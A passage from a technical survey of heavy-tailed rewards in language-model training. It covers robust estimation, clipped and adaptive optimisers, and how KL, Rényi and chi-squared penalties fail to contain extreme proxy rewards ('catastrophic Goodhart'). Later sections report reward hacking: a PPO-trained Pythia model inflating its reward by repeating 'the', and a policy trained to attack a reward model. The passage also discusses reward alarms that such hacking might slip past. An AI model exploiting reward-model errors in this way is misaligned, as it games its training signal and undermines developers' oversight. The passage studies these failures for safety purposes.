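Better estimates of a mean lead directly to guarantees for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown mean rewards. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Bubeck and colleagues add a confidence margin to each option's robust estimate and choose the option with the highest total. An option whose mean is Δ below the best adds regret of order (1/Δ)^(1/(p−1)) log n over n rounds. With finite variance this becomes (log n)/Δ, the same order as for bounded rewards. At p = 1.5 it becomes (log n)/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the regret instead of doubling it.

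This slowdown is unavoidable, and the proof uses options whose value comes entirely from rare rewards. For p = 1.5 and a gap of 0.1, one option gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.008, the other gives the same reward with probability 0.004, and both give zero otherwise. No estimator can tell them apart until the learner has seen enough of the rare rewards. In the worst case over all gaps, regret grows as n^(1/p), compared with √n for bounded rewards.

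Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the theory to problems in which each action also changes the state. With S states, A actions and T steps, they prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least order

(SA)^((p−1)/p) · T^(1/p)

on some problem. Their algorithm Heavy-UCRL2 has a regret of at most order DS√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/p), ignoring logarithms, where D measures how long it takes to move between states. The first term comes from learning how actions change the state and the second from learning the rewards. For bounded rewards the first usually dominates, but at p = 1.5 the second grows as T^(2/3) and eventually overtakes it. A second algorithm, Heavy-Q-Learning, sets rewards beyond a growing threshold to zero and matches the lower bound's dependence on S, A and T.

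Zhuang and Sui also explain why the ordinary average fails in such algorithms. A valid confidence margin for the average grows over time until it far exceeds the differences between actions, and the learner then explores at random. If the learner uses the narrow margin that suits bounded rewards, it can settle on a poor action too early. Their algorithms avoid both failures but require p and a bound on the corresponding moment as inputs. Zhuang and Sui also adapted the truncation rule to a neural network, in an algorithm called Heavy-DQN.

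In language generation, the transitions don't have to be learned, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. But bounds that grow with the number of states are far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens. Bounds for linear models depend instead on d, the number of known features that determine the expected reward.

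*Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (Li and Sun, 2023) proves a regret bound for linear bandits with finite variance. The bound is of order d√(Σₜ νₜ²) + d up to logarithms, where νₜ² is the reward variance in round t. This matches the known rate for bounded rewards. The method fits the linear model with a loss that is quadratic for small errors and nearly linear for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* extends the approach to infinite variance. If the noise level stays constant over T rounds, its regret bound is of order d·T^(1/p), which reduces to d√T at p = 2.

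Finite variance therefore suffices for the usual rate in these models, and the Weibull, lognormal and a = 3 power-law examples in the first section all have finite variance. The bound still grows with the standard deviation, though. The results also rely on further assumptions. In the bandit version of Li and Sun's method, the learner observes the variance of each reward. Their extension to problems with changing states requires the squared reward to have a bounded variance, which implies a finite fourth moment and excludes power laws with a tail index of 4 or less. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards* relaxes this to a moment of order slightly above p.

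### Learning from logged answers

A learner that reuses an older policy's answers has to average products of rewards and likelihood ratios, which can be heavy-tailed. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the average of these products z₁, …, zₙ with

(1/λ) log( (1/n) Σᵢ e^(λzᵢ) ), with λ < 0.

As zᵢ grows, e^(λzᵢ) approaches zero, so one arbitrarily large value can raise the estimate by only a limited amount, about 1/(|λ|n) if the other values are near zero. The estimator approaches the ordinary average as λ approaches 0.

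Behnamnia and colleagues tested it on a power law with a tail index of 1.5 and a mean of 1, using λ = −0.1 and 10,000 repetitions. With 1,000 draws per repetition, the mean squared error was 1.02 for the ordinary average and 0.060 for the new estimator. But the new estimator had a downward bias of about 0.16 whether the sample contained 10 draws or 10,000, and at 10,000 the squared bias made up half of the remaining error. A fixed λ never removes this bias, so λ has to approach zero as the sample grows for the estimate to converge to the mean.

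The regret of the learned policy provably falls as n^(−(p−1)/p) when the weighted rewards have a bounded moment of order p. The result assumes positive rewards and one fixed set of logged data. The advantages in PPO and GRPO can be negative, and the factor e^(λz) grows exponentially as z becomes more negative, so the estimator would amplify large negative outliers.

### Why plain gradient descent can fail

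Most of the recent theory is about optimisation in general, which includes policy-gradient training. An algorithm minimises a function f, here minus the average reward, using noisy gradients. The usual assumptions are that f has a lower bound, that its gradient changes by at most L (the smoothness constant) times the distance moved, that the noisy gradient equals the true gradient on average, and that the noise satisfies E‖noise‖^p ≤ σ^p at every parameter setting.

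A one-parameter example shows how plain stochastic gradient descent fails. Let f(x) = x²/2, so the true gradient is x and the noisy one is x + ξ. A step of size η leads to x′ = (1 − η)x − ηξ, and

E[x′²] = (1 − η)²x² + η²E[ξ²].

If ξ has infinite variance, the expected value of f is infinite after a single step, however small η is. Most runs look normal for long stretches, but occasional jumps are so large that they dominate the expectation. He, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Complexity of normalized stochastic first-order methods with momentum under heavy-tailed noise* that plain stochastic gradient methods can diverge for p between 1 and 2.

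### Clipped and normalised steps

Clipping the gradient at length c makes every moment finite but introduces bias. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) bounds the bias and mean squared error of the clipped gradient for noise of constant scale σ. If the true gradient has length at most c/2, the bias is at most a constant times σ^p/c^(p−1), and the mean squared error is at most a constant times σ^p·c^(2−p). At p = 1.5, quadrupling c halves the bound on the bias and doubles the bound on the mean squared error.

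The threshold therefore has to grow with the length of the run. For convex problems, in which every local minimum is global, Nekrasova and colleagues let c grow as K^(1/p) over a run of K steps and show that the gap to the best value of f falls as K^(−(p−1)/p), up to logarithms. With a fixed threshold, the guarantee stops improving at a level proportional to σ^p/c^(p−1). To prove that this limit is real, they construct a problem with lopsided noise in which the clipped gradient points away from the optimum on average, and no step-size schedule fixed in advance gets below that level. A power law with a = 1.5 has an infinite moment of order 1.5, so a moment condition holds only for smaller p. Their theorem instead uses a condition on the tail probability, which also holds at p = 1.5 itself, a case that many earlier theorems miss.

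Because language-model training is not convex, theorists prove only that the average length of the true gradient over T steps becomes small as T grows. Clipped gradient descent can achieve a rate of T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)), the best possible for any method under the standard assumptions, but only when p and other constants of the problem are known. He and colleagues point out that the theorems require large clipping thresholds, while practitioners usually choose small ones. A small threshold clips almost every gradient, so the steps have nearly constant length.

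Normalised methods set the length of every step in advance. The algorithm of He and colleagues keeps a running average m of past gradients and moves by η·m/‖m‖, so an outlier cannot produce a long step, although it can turn m towards itself for some time. When p is known, the method matches the best rate up to logarithms. When p is unknown, step sizes proportional to k^(−3/4) at step k and averaging weights proportional to k^(−1/2) still give a rate of T^(−(p−1)/(2p)), again up to logarithms. Neither version requires knowledge of L or σ.

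*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) clips each sample's gradient before averaging, with threshold σk^(1/p) for the k-th sample in a batch. With a suitable constant step size, the average squared gradient length is at most 9LD/T, where D is the initial gap between f and its lower bound, but the required batch size grows as T^(p/(2(p−1))). If σ²/(LD) equals 1, a run of 1,000 steps needs batches of 1,000 samples at p = 2, about 32,000 at p = 1.5 and a billion at p = 1.2.

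With a fixed batch of n samples, the bound never falls below 8σ²n^(−2(p−1)/p), which is σ²/8 for 512 samples and p = 1.5. The assumptions already imply that the squared gradient is at most σ², so in this case the theorem guarantees at most an eightfold improvement, however long the run. Practical results can be better than worst-case bounds. In supervised training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text, with no rewards, Nobile and Grohs found that clipping each small batch before adding the gradients together could outperform the usual method of clipping once at the end.

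### AdaGrad and the limits of adaptive theory

AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Liu, 2026) proves that unmodified AdaGrad converges at the rate T^(−(3p−4)/(4p)), up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the value of p. This bound is useful only for p above 4/3. Liu also shows that AdaGrad cannot in general match the best possible rate. AdaGrad-Norm, a variant that uses one divisor for all parameters, achieves T^(−(p−1)/(2p)) for every p above 1 if f also has an upper bound.

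The table translates these rates into the factor by which a run must lengthen to halve the guaranteed gradient length, ignoring logarithms.

| Method | Needs to know p | p = 2 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped gradient descent | yes | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| Normalised steps with momentum | yes | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| Normalised steps with momentum | no | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| AdaGrad-Norm, bounded f | no | 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
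| AdaGrad | no | 16 | 4,096 | no guarantee |

All five rows match when the variance is finite. AdaGrad's poor result at p = 1.5 may be due to the proof rather than the algorithm, since Liu does not establish whether the upper or the lower bound is loose. Liu also leaves open whether Adam and AdamW, the adaptive methods most used for language models, converge at all under heavy-tailed noise. An earlier analysis by Chezhegov and colleagues covers only modified versions that either clip the gradients or omit the current gradient from the divisor.

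### How long Adam remembers an outlier

Adam's divisor is the square root of a running average, vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ², where gₜ is one parameter's gradient at step t. Suppose gradients normally have size 1, so v has settled at 1, and a single gradient of size 100 arrives. With β₂ = 0.999 the average becomes

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11,

and since √11 ≈ 3.3, later steps are 3.3 times smaller than usual. The excess of 10 shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 690 steps to halve. Steps need about 3,750 updates to regain 90% of their normal size. Added up over the whole recovery, the lost movement equals about 1,540 ordinary steps.

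With β₂ = 0.95, the same outlier raises v to about 501 and makes the next steps 22 times smaller. But the excess in v now halves every 13.5 steps, so steps regain 90% of their normal size after about 150 updates, and the total loss is about 95 normal-sized steps. The larger divisor also reduces the outlier's own effect. With the usual momentum constant of 0.9, the outlier moves the parameter by a total of about 30 times the learning rate at β₂ = 0.999 and about 6 times at β₂ = 0.95.

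The difference matters most when outliers recur. If one occurs every 500 updates, v never returns to its normal level at β₂ = 0.999, and ordinary steps stay four to five times too small. At β₂ = 0.95, most steps between outliers are nearly their normal size. A shorter memory also makes the divisor noisier on ordinary gradients. This example doesn't show that effect because its ordinary gradients are all the same size.

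### How well the assumptions fit language models

The smoothness constant L has to hold at every parameter setting, and for a policy gradient it grows with the largest reward. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two answers, worth R and 0, and a single parameter θ gives the first answer probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is Rσ(θ), and the maximum size of its second derivative, which is L, is about 0.096R. Raising R from 1 to 1,000 makes L a thousand times larger, and Nobile and Grohs' theorem then requires a step size a thousand times smaller. A reward that the starting policy almost never receives raises L just as much, because L must also cover policies that receive it often. For deep networks a finite global L may not exist, and Liu lists weaker smoothness conditions as future work.

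The noise condition has a similar problem. The theorems allow the noise distribution to change with the parameters, as it does when the policy generates its own data, but a single σ must bound the noise throughout. An answer with a reward of 1,000 adds 1 to the second moment of the reward when its probability is one in a million, and 1,000 when its probability is one in a thousand. Training that makes the answer more common therefore changes the noise level by orders of magnitude. Nekrasova and colleagues let the noise scale grow in proportion to the true gradient, but this helps only partly. While the answer's probability q is small, the noise grows roughly as √q and the gradient as q, so the noise rises long before the gradient does.

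A small gradient also does not imply a good policy. If a policy produces the same answer every time, its score function and gradient are close to zero, regardless of the answer's quality. A run that collapses onto a wrongly scored answer therefore satisfies these convergence theorems, as does one that finds the best answer.

Clipping causes a different error when large rewards are correct and lie mostly in one tail. Suppose the opening tokens of a program commit the model to one of two approaches. The safe approach always earns 1, and the ambitious one earns 200 in 1% of attempts and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. With rewards capped at 50, the ambitious approach averages 0.5, so training moves the policy towards the safe one. If the cap stays fixed, more data moves the policy further in the wrong direction. The bias would largely cancel if the large rewards were symmetric noise, and a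 threshold that grows with the sample size would eventually remove it.

None of these theorems covers PPO or GRPO as developers use them. The optimisation results assume a gradient that is correct on average for a fixed f. PPO's clipped ratios break that assumption once the algorithm reuses a batch, and its learned value network changes during training. GRPO breaks it even on the first step, because dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the expected gradient. Most implementations also use Adam or AdamW, whose convergence under heavy-tailed noise is still unproven. The theorems most closely match a plain policy gradient on fresh samples with clipped or normalised steps, assuming the smoothness and noise conditions hold. For GRPO, bias is a bigger problem than infinite variance in the rewards, because normalisation caps every advantage.

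## Theory of the optimum: why a KL penalty may not contain extreme rewards

Exact gradients would remove the sampling noise, but training would still climb towards whichever policies the objective rates highest. Most recipes with a reward model maximise

E_π[U] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where U is the proxy reward, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the price of moving away from it. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy into true utility and error, U = V + X, and ask which policies this objective favours when the error has a heavy tail.

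### The best policy under a KL penalty

When the objective has a maximum, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, a change known as exponential tilting:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = E_ref[e^(U/β)].

The highest attainable value of the objective is β log Z. If the reward is heavy-tailed in the broad sense of the first section, Z is infinite for every β. The objective then has no maximum, however large β is, because for any policy, another policy scores higher.

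A bounded reward keeps Z finite, but a rare answer can still dominate it. The earlier scorer returns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and noise around 0 otherwise. With β = 10, tilting multiplies the weight of the extreme answers by e^100, and the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. Keeping their share below one half requires a β of about 145. At that β, an answer with a reward of 1 gains only 0.7% in probability relative to an answer with a reward of 0, so a β large enough to contain the extreme answers also keeps the policy from learning much from ordinary differences in reward.

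### A huge reward for almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, some other distribution has a mean above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen level. Their construction picks a high threshold t, raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, and scales down everything else evenly. Rewards above t average more than t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The cost is at most about

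(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)).

When U has a heavy tail, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls to zero as the threshold t rises. The KL divergence instead stays near c at every threshold if the tail is exponential, with P(U > t) = e^(−t), because the logarithm then equals t.

A Pareto reward with P(U > t) = t^(−2) for t ≥ 1 shows the sizes involved. Its mean is 2, and rewards above a threshold t average 2t. Raising the chance of exceeding 10,000 from 10^(−8) to 10^(−3) adds 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 to the mean. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the KL divergence is

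0.001 · log(10^5) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105.

Higher thresholds give the same gain for less. The last column shows the Rényi divergence of order 2.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10^(−8) | 10^(−3) | 22 | 0.0105 | 4.6 |
| 10^6 | 10^(−12) | 10^(−5) | 22 | 0.00015 | 4.6 |
| 10^8 | 10^(−16) | 10^(−7) | 22 | 0.000002 | 4.6 |

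If the reward is normally distributed, by contrast, raising its mean by k standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least k²/2 nats. A divergence of 0.0105 nats can therefore raise the mean by only about 0.14 standard deviations, and a rise of 20 standard deviations requires at least 200 nats.

The effect can also occur when the reward has finite variance. With the Weibull tail e^(−√t), for example, a gain of 20 in expected reward requires a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats at a threshold of 10,000 and about 0.02 nats at a threshold of a million.

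To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each whole answer by a factor that depends only on its reward. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions over answers equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Any distribution over answers also defines a policy. The probability of each next token is the share of probability, among answers that begin with the tokens so far, that belongs to answers continuing with that token.

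### What happens to true utility

For any policy and any s > 0,

s·E_π[V] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[e^(sV)].

If V has a light upper tail, the last term is finite for some s, so a limit on KL also limits average utility. As KL goes to zero, the highest possible average utility falls to that of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues combine this bound with the heavy-tailed construction to show that some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and vanishing KL, but average utility no higher than before training. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

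The argument allows any relationship between error and utility, but it requires utility, V, to be light-tailed. If V is heavy-tailed too, its average could rise or fall a long way even when the KL divergence is small, depending on which extreme answers the policy makes more likely.

Some implementations adjust β during training to hold KL at a target value. Kwa and colleagues expect utility to stay near its starting level even then, because extra KL raises proxy reward far more through errors than through quality. A calculation with the Pareto error supports them. Suppose utility is an independent standard normal variable, the KL target is 0.5 nats, and the policy can exploit the error only by more often producing answers whose error exceeds 10^6. Using all the KL to improve quality would raise utility by one standard deviation. Using it all on the error makes 2.2% of answers exceed 10^6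 and raises the proxy by about 44,000. At that point, the proxy is still rising at about 84,000 per additional nat, so the split that maximizes proxy reward raises utility by only about 0.00001.

### Light tails and the role of independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove a favourable result. If error and utility are both light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. The printed theorem omits independence, but their discussion lists it as an assumption. With independence, the tilting factor splits into e^(X/β)·e^(V/β), and the error's factor cancels from the average of V:

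E_π*[V] = E_ref[V·e^(V/β)] / E_ref[e^(V/β)].

The exponential tail is a boundary case that this theorem does not handle well. Suppose X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal. As β falls towards 1, the average error and the KL both grow without limit, while the average utility only approaches 1. A cap on KL would therefore still bound both averages. No optimum exists below β = 1. The theorem's limit makes sense only for tails that eventually fall faster than every exponential, as the normal tail does.

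If error and utility are not independent, the favourable result can fail even for normal-like tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from answers with mediocre utility, because the error on those answers has a wider spread than utility. Kwa and colleagues put the average utility of answers above a rising proxy-reward threshold at 0 in the limit, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the selected answers increasingly have V near 1. Average utility stays bounded in either case, and the same is true at the KL optimum as β falls.

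This matters because reward-model errors probably depend on quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, yet heavy optimisation has lowered quality in experiments. They suggest this dependence as an explanation. A light tail rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed KL, but does not by itself make the proxy safe to optimise.

The same split between light and heavy tails appears when a procedure keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. The table lists the results and their assumptions.

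| Procedure | Tails | Result | Independence of X and V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any policy with small KL | Proxy heavy | Proxy reward can be arbitrarily high | Not needed |
| Any policy with small KL | Utility light | Utility stays near or below its starting average | Not needed |
| KL penalty with β → 0 | Both light, V unbounded | Average utility grows without limit | Needed |
| Keep only U ≥ t, with t → ∞ | X heavy, V much lighter | Average utility returns to its starting value | Needed |
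| Keep only U > t, with t → ∞ | X lighter than any exponential, V unbounded | Average utility grows without limit | Needed |

The heavy-tailed selection result depends on the property described in the first section, that an unusually large sum is usually due to one enormous term. If X + V exceeds a very high threshold, X almost certainly exceeds it on its own, and we learn almost nothing about V.

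Kwa and colleagues simulated this by drawing N pairs of utility and error and keeping the pair with the highest sum, for N up to 65,536. The standard deviation of utility was twice that of the error, except with one error distribution that had infinite variance. With normal errors, the selected utility rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first, then in most cases began to decline at an N between about 100 and 1,000. Moderate selection can therefore raise utility even when extreme selection does not.

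### Rényi penalties

KL is weak here because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). In the first row of the Pareto table, w is 10^5 for the extreme answers. With β = 1, the KL penalty on each of them is log(10^5) ≈ 11.5, against an average reward of 20,000. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 uses a power of the ratio instead:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_ref[w^α].

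Zhang and colleagues derive the policy that maximises expected reward when D_α must stay below a limit. For each answer, the constrained problem reduces to choosing w to maximise (U − t)w − λw^α, where t and λ enforce the constraints. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w(y) ∝ (U(y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1)),

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The limit on D_α binds unless it is loose enough to let the policy put all its probability on the highest-reward answers.

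Zhang and colleagues call this a truncated power law. The truncation gives zero probability to answers with rewards below t. At high rewards, the weight still grows with the reward, but much more slowly than under exponential tilting. With t = 0 and α = 2, a reward of 100 gets ten times the weight of a reward of 10. Under exponential tilting with β = 5, the ratio is e^18, or about 66 million.

Whether a given order controls a given tail follows from Hölder's inequality. For a non-negative reward,

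E_π[U] = E_ref[wU] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_ref[U^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

A limit on D_α bounds the first factor. The second is finite only if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1), which is also the moment condition in Zhang and colleagues' derivation. For a power law with tail index a, this requires α/(α − 1) < a, or

α > a/(a − 1).

The threshold construction confirms that this requirement is not an artefact of the inequality. If P(U > t) = t^(−a) and the new policy exceeds t with probability c/t, the extreme answers contribute

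(c/t)^α · (t^(−a))^(1−α) = c^α · t^(a(α−1) − α)

to E_ref[w^α]. When α is below a/(a − 1), the exponent of t is negative and the Rényi cost vanishes at high thresholds, just as the KL cost does. Above a/(a − 1), the cost grows with the threshold.

Order 2 is therefore enough for a = 3 but fails when a is below 2. At a = 1.5, the order-2 penalty for a gain of 20 falls from 0.043 at a threshold of 10^6 to 0.0044 at 10^8. Preventing this decline requires an order above 3 at a = 1.5 and above 11 at a = 1.1.

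The Pareto example has a = 2, exactly on the boundary for order 2, so its Rényi divergence stays at 4.6 in every row. A policy can still raise the mean reward without limit at a fixed order-2 divergence by spreading extra probability over many levels of reward. But the gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the largest reward, so this is hardly a practical concern.

Sub-Weibull rewards have finite moments of every order, so any α above 1 is enough. For them Zhang and colleagues prove an explicit bound:

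E_π[U] − E_ref[U] ≤ K·( 2^(1/θ)·[D_α(π ‖ π_ref) + c]^(1/θ) + 2 ).

K measures the scale of the reward around its mean, θ is the tail parameter from the first section, and c depends on α and θ. The bound rules out unlimited proxy reward at a fixed divergence, but it is loose for small changes. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, it allows a gain of at least 8.9K even for a policy identical to the starting model. If the reward has a finite standard deviation σ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an upper bound of σ√(e^(D₂) − 1), which goes to zero as the policy approaches the starting model. Zhang and colleagues' bound is tighter for large divergences because it grows as a power of D_α, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows exponentially.

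Both bounds limit the proxy reward but don't establish whether utility improves. As α grows, the power 1/(α − 1) goes to zero and the optimum approaches a cut-off, where the policy samples only from the highest-reward answers, in their original proportions. This is the selection rule in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent, average utility returns to its starting value when the cut-off is high enough. A Rényi penalty keeps the proxy reward finite, but the selected answers will be good only if its limit is also tight enough.

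### Chi-squared penalties and the true reward

The chi-squared divergence χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²] is the order-2 Rényi divergence on a different scale, since D₂ = log(1 + χ²). It has a separate literature, motivated by errors in the reward model rather than heavy tails. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies policies fitted to a fixed set of human preferences, with true rewards between 0 and R_max. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by as much as e^(R_max/β). Adding a chi-squared term lowers this limit to about 1 + R_max/β. At R_max/β = 10, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

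Huang and colleagues give an example with no extreme rewards. A safe answer has probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of preference pairs; one has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The remaining answers have reward 0. The probability that neither rare answer appears in the data does not vanish as n grows, and when neither appears, the fitted reward model may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong rare answer.

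For n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-penalised optimum raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.05% to 50%. The expected true reward is then 0.25, about the same as under the starting policy. With the combined penalty at the same β, the wrong answer's probability rises to only 0.4%, and the expected true reward is 0.49. A KL penalty can thus fail even when no reward exceeds 1, if β is small and the reward model is wrong about a rare answer.

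A chi-squared penalty suits this problem because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves. Huang and colleagues show that if the model's root-mean-square error on reward differences is ε for answers from the starting policy, its average error under the new policy is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). KL gives no comparable guarantee. However, the stronger penalty also holds back rare answers that are good. At R_max/β = 10, a correct answer with a starting probability of 0.01% can reach only about 0.1%, whereas under a KL penalty it could become the most common answer.

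Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true reward itself. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation ρ > 0 on the starting policy's answers. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ),

where each gain is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the starting policy. The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²). With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in the true reward. The theorem does not promise that such a policy exists, but it gives developers a condition to check.

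The bound needs finite standard deviations, so it does not cover power laws with a tail index of 2 or less. Even a finite standard deviation can be hard to estimate. The penalty coefficient that Laidlaw and colleagues derive is proportional to the proxy's standard deviation. Most batches of 512 answers from the earlier scorer contain no reward of 1,000, and a developer who estimated the standard deviation from such a batch would set the penalty about thirty times too low.

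Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the penalties in language-model training, using a larger reward model to supply the "true" reward. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Most of the benefit on this ordinary reward model therefore came from using either penalty, and the 0.13 difference between them is smaller than the 0.27 spread among the KL runs.

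### Would training reach such policies?

The theorems show that policies with enormous proxy reward and little KL exist, but gradient updates may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it more likely that reward and KL both grow during training, which would allow utility to improve. In the Pareto example, the policies that need the least KL are also the hardest to find, because they depend on rare answers that an update can reinforce only if the policy samples them. A run of 1,000 batches of 512 answers from the starting policy has about a 0.5% chance of producing a reward above 10,000, and about one chance in two million of producing one above 10^6.

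Training can reach the extreme answers gradually, though. The largest reward in those 512,000 answers would typically be around 700. If the features that produce it also produce larger rewards when exaggerated, each update makes answers with even larger rewards easier to sample. Kwa and colleagues showed that this can happen with PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open language model. Their proxy reward was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Although an adaptive penalty targeted a KL of 0.5, the proxy reward passed 10^9 and the model's answers filled up with "the".

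The demonstration relied on an artificial error that the policy could increase one word at a time. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the outcome. The policy also differed from the one constructed in the theorem, which writes normal answers almost all the time. Zhang and colleagues later found unusually large rewards from an unmodified reward model by training a policy to attack it.

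Another objection is that a simple alarm on the highest reward in each batch would catch extreme rewards if they appear in training and are large enough to change the policy. This is a good answer to the Pareto example. If extreme rewards occur at a frequency of 10^(−3), 40% of batches of 512 would trigger an alarm set at 10,000, and even at 10^(−5) about one batch in 200 would. Reading the outputs is a much weaker safeguard, since 1,000 random answers from the second policy would include an extreme one only 1% of the time. Reward alarms still miss outliers that are extreme only within their group of answers, and someone has to inspect each answer that triggers an alarm to see whether its reward is wrong.

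Bounding the reward removes the theorem's premise, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A wider range gives less protection, however, because Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in mean reward to R√(KL/2), where R is the range of the rewards. At a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats, the limit is 0.07 for a range of 1 and 7,200 for a range of 100,000.

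The bound also has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a saturating function to the average reward instead. Once the average is high enough to saturate the function, a policy can improve the objective only by reducing KL. The best policies then keep the average high with increasingly rare and extreme answers, and utility falls back to its starting level.

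GRPO's group normalisation caps every advantage, so the theorems about average reward minus a KL penalty do not describe where its updates lead. But Huang and colleagues' example shows that an error can mislead a policy without being large.

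## Measurements: how heavy the tails are in practice

The theorems on catastrophic Goodhart assume a heavy-tailed reward, so their relevance to a real training run depends on the tail of its reward scores. Developers can only estimate that tail from a finite sample, which contains few extreme values. Researchers mostly use the Hill estimator, quantile plots, kurtosis and the empirical moment generating function, all of which can give misleading results on small samples.

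### Four instruments and their errors

The Hill estimator assumes a power law and estimates its tail index from the largest values. Sort the sample so that X₍₁₎ is the largest value, and choose how many of the top values, k, to use. The estimate is

H = (1/k) Σᵢ log( X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎ ), for i = 1, …, k.

If X follows a power law, the logarithm of X/u above a threshold u is exponentially distributed with mean 1/a. H therefore estimates 1/a, with a standard error of about H/√k. Analysts plot H against k and look for a range in which H stays roughly constant. For the normal, exponential and Weibull laws, H instead drifts towards zero as the threshold rises, but calculations of the expected values show that the drift is slow.

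| Law | H from the top 1% | H from the top 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Taken literally, the first entry would give a normal variable a tail index of 7.7. The top 0.1% of a sample of 30,000 is only 30 values, so the standard error for the power law is 0.06. That is nearly as large as the gap between the last two rows, so it is hard to distinguish the Weibull tail from the power law with a sample of this size.

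The estimate also depends on where zero lies. Adding 5 to every value of a standard normal sample lowers H at the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.04. This is awkward for reward models, whose scores have an arbitrary zero.

A quantile plot shows the sorted sample against the values typical of a reference distribution. A straight line indicates agreement, and points that curve upwards at the right end indicate a heavier tail than the reference. But the right end has very few points, so one stray point there is weak evidence of a heavy tail. For exponential data with mean 1, the gap between the largest and second-largest values averages 1 at any sample size and exceeds 3 in 5% of samples.

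A related approach fits the distribution of sample maxima. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) sorts reward distributions by the limiting law of their maximum: Fréchet for power laws, Weibull for some laws with a finite upper end, and Gumbel for many others. It also notes that the maximum of a normal sample approaches the Gumbel law slowly, so a poor fit may only reflect a small sample. A good Gumbel fit doesn't show whether the tail is heavy, since the Gumbel class includes both the normal and the heavy-tailed lognormal.

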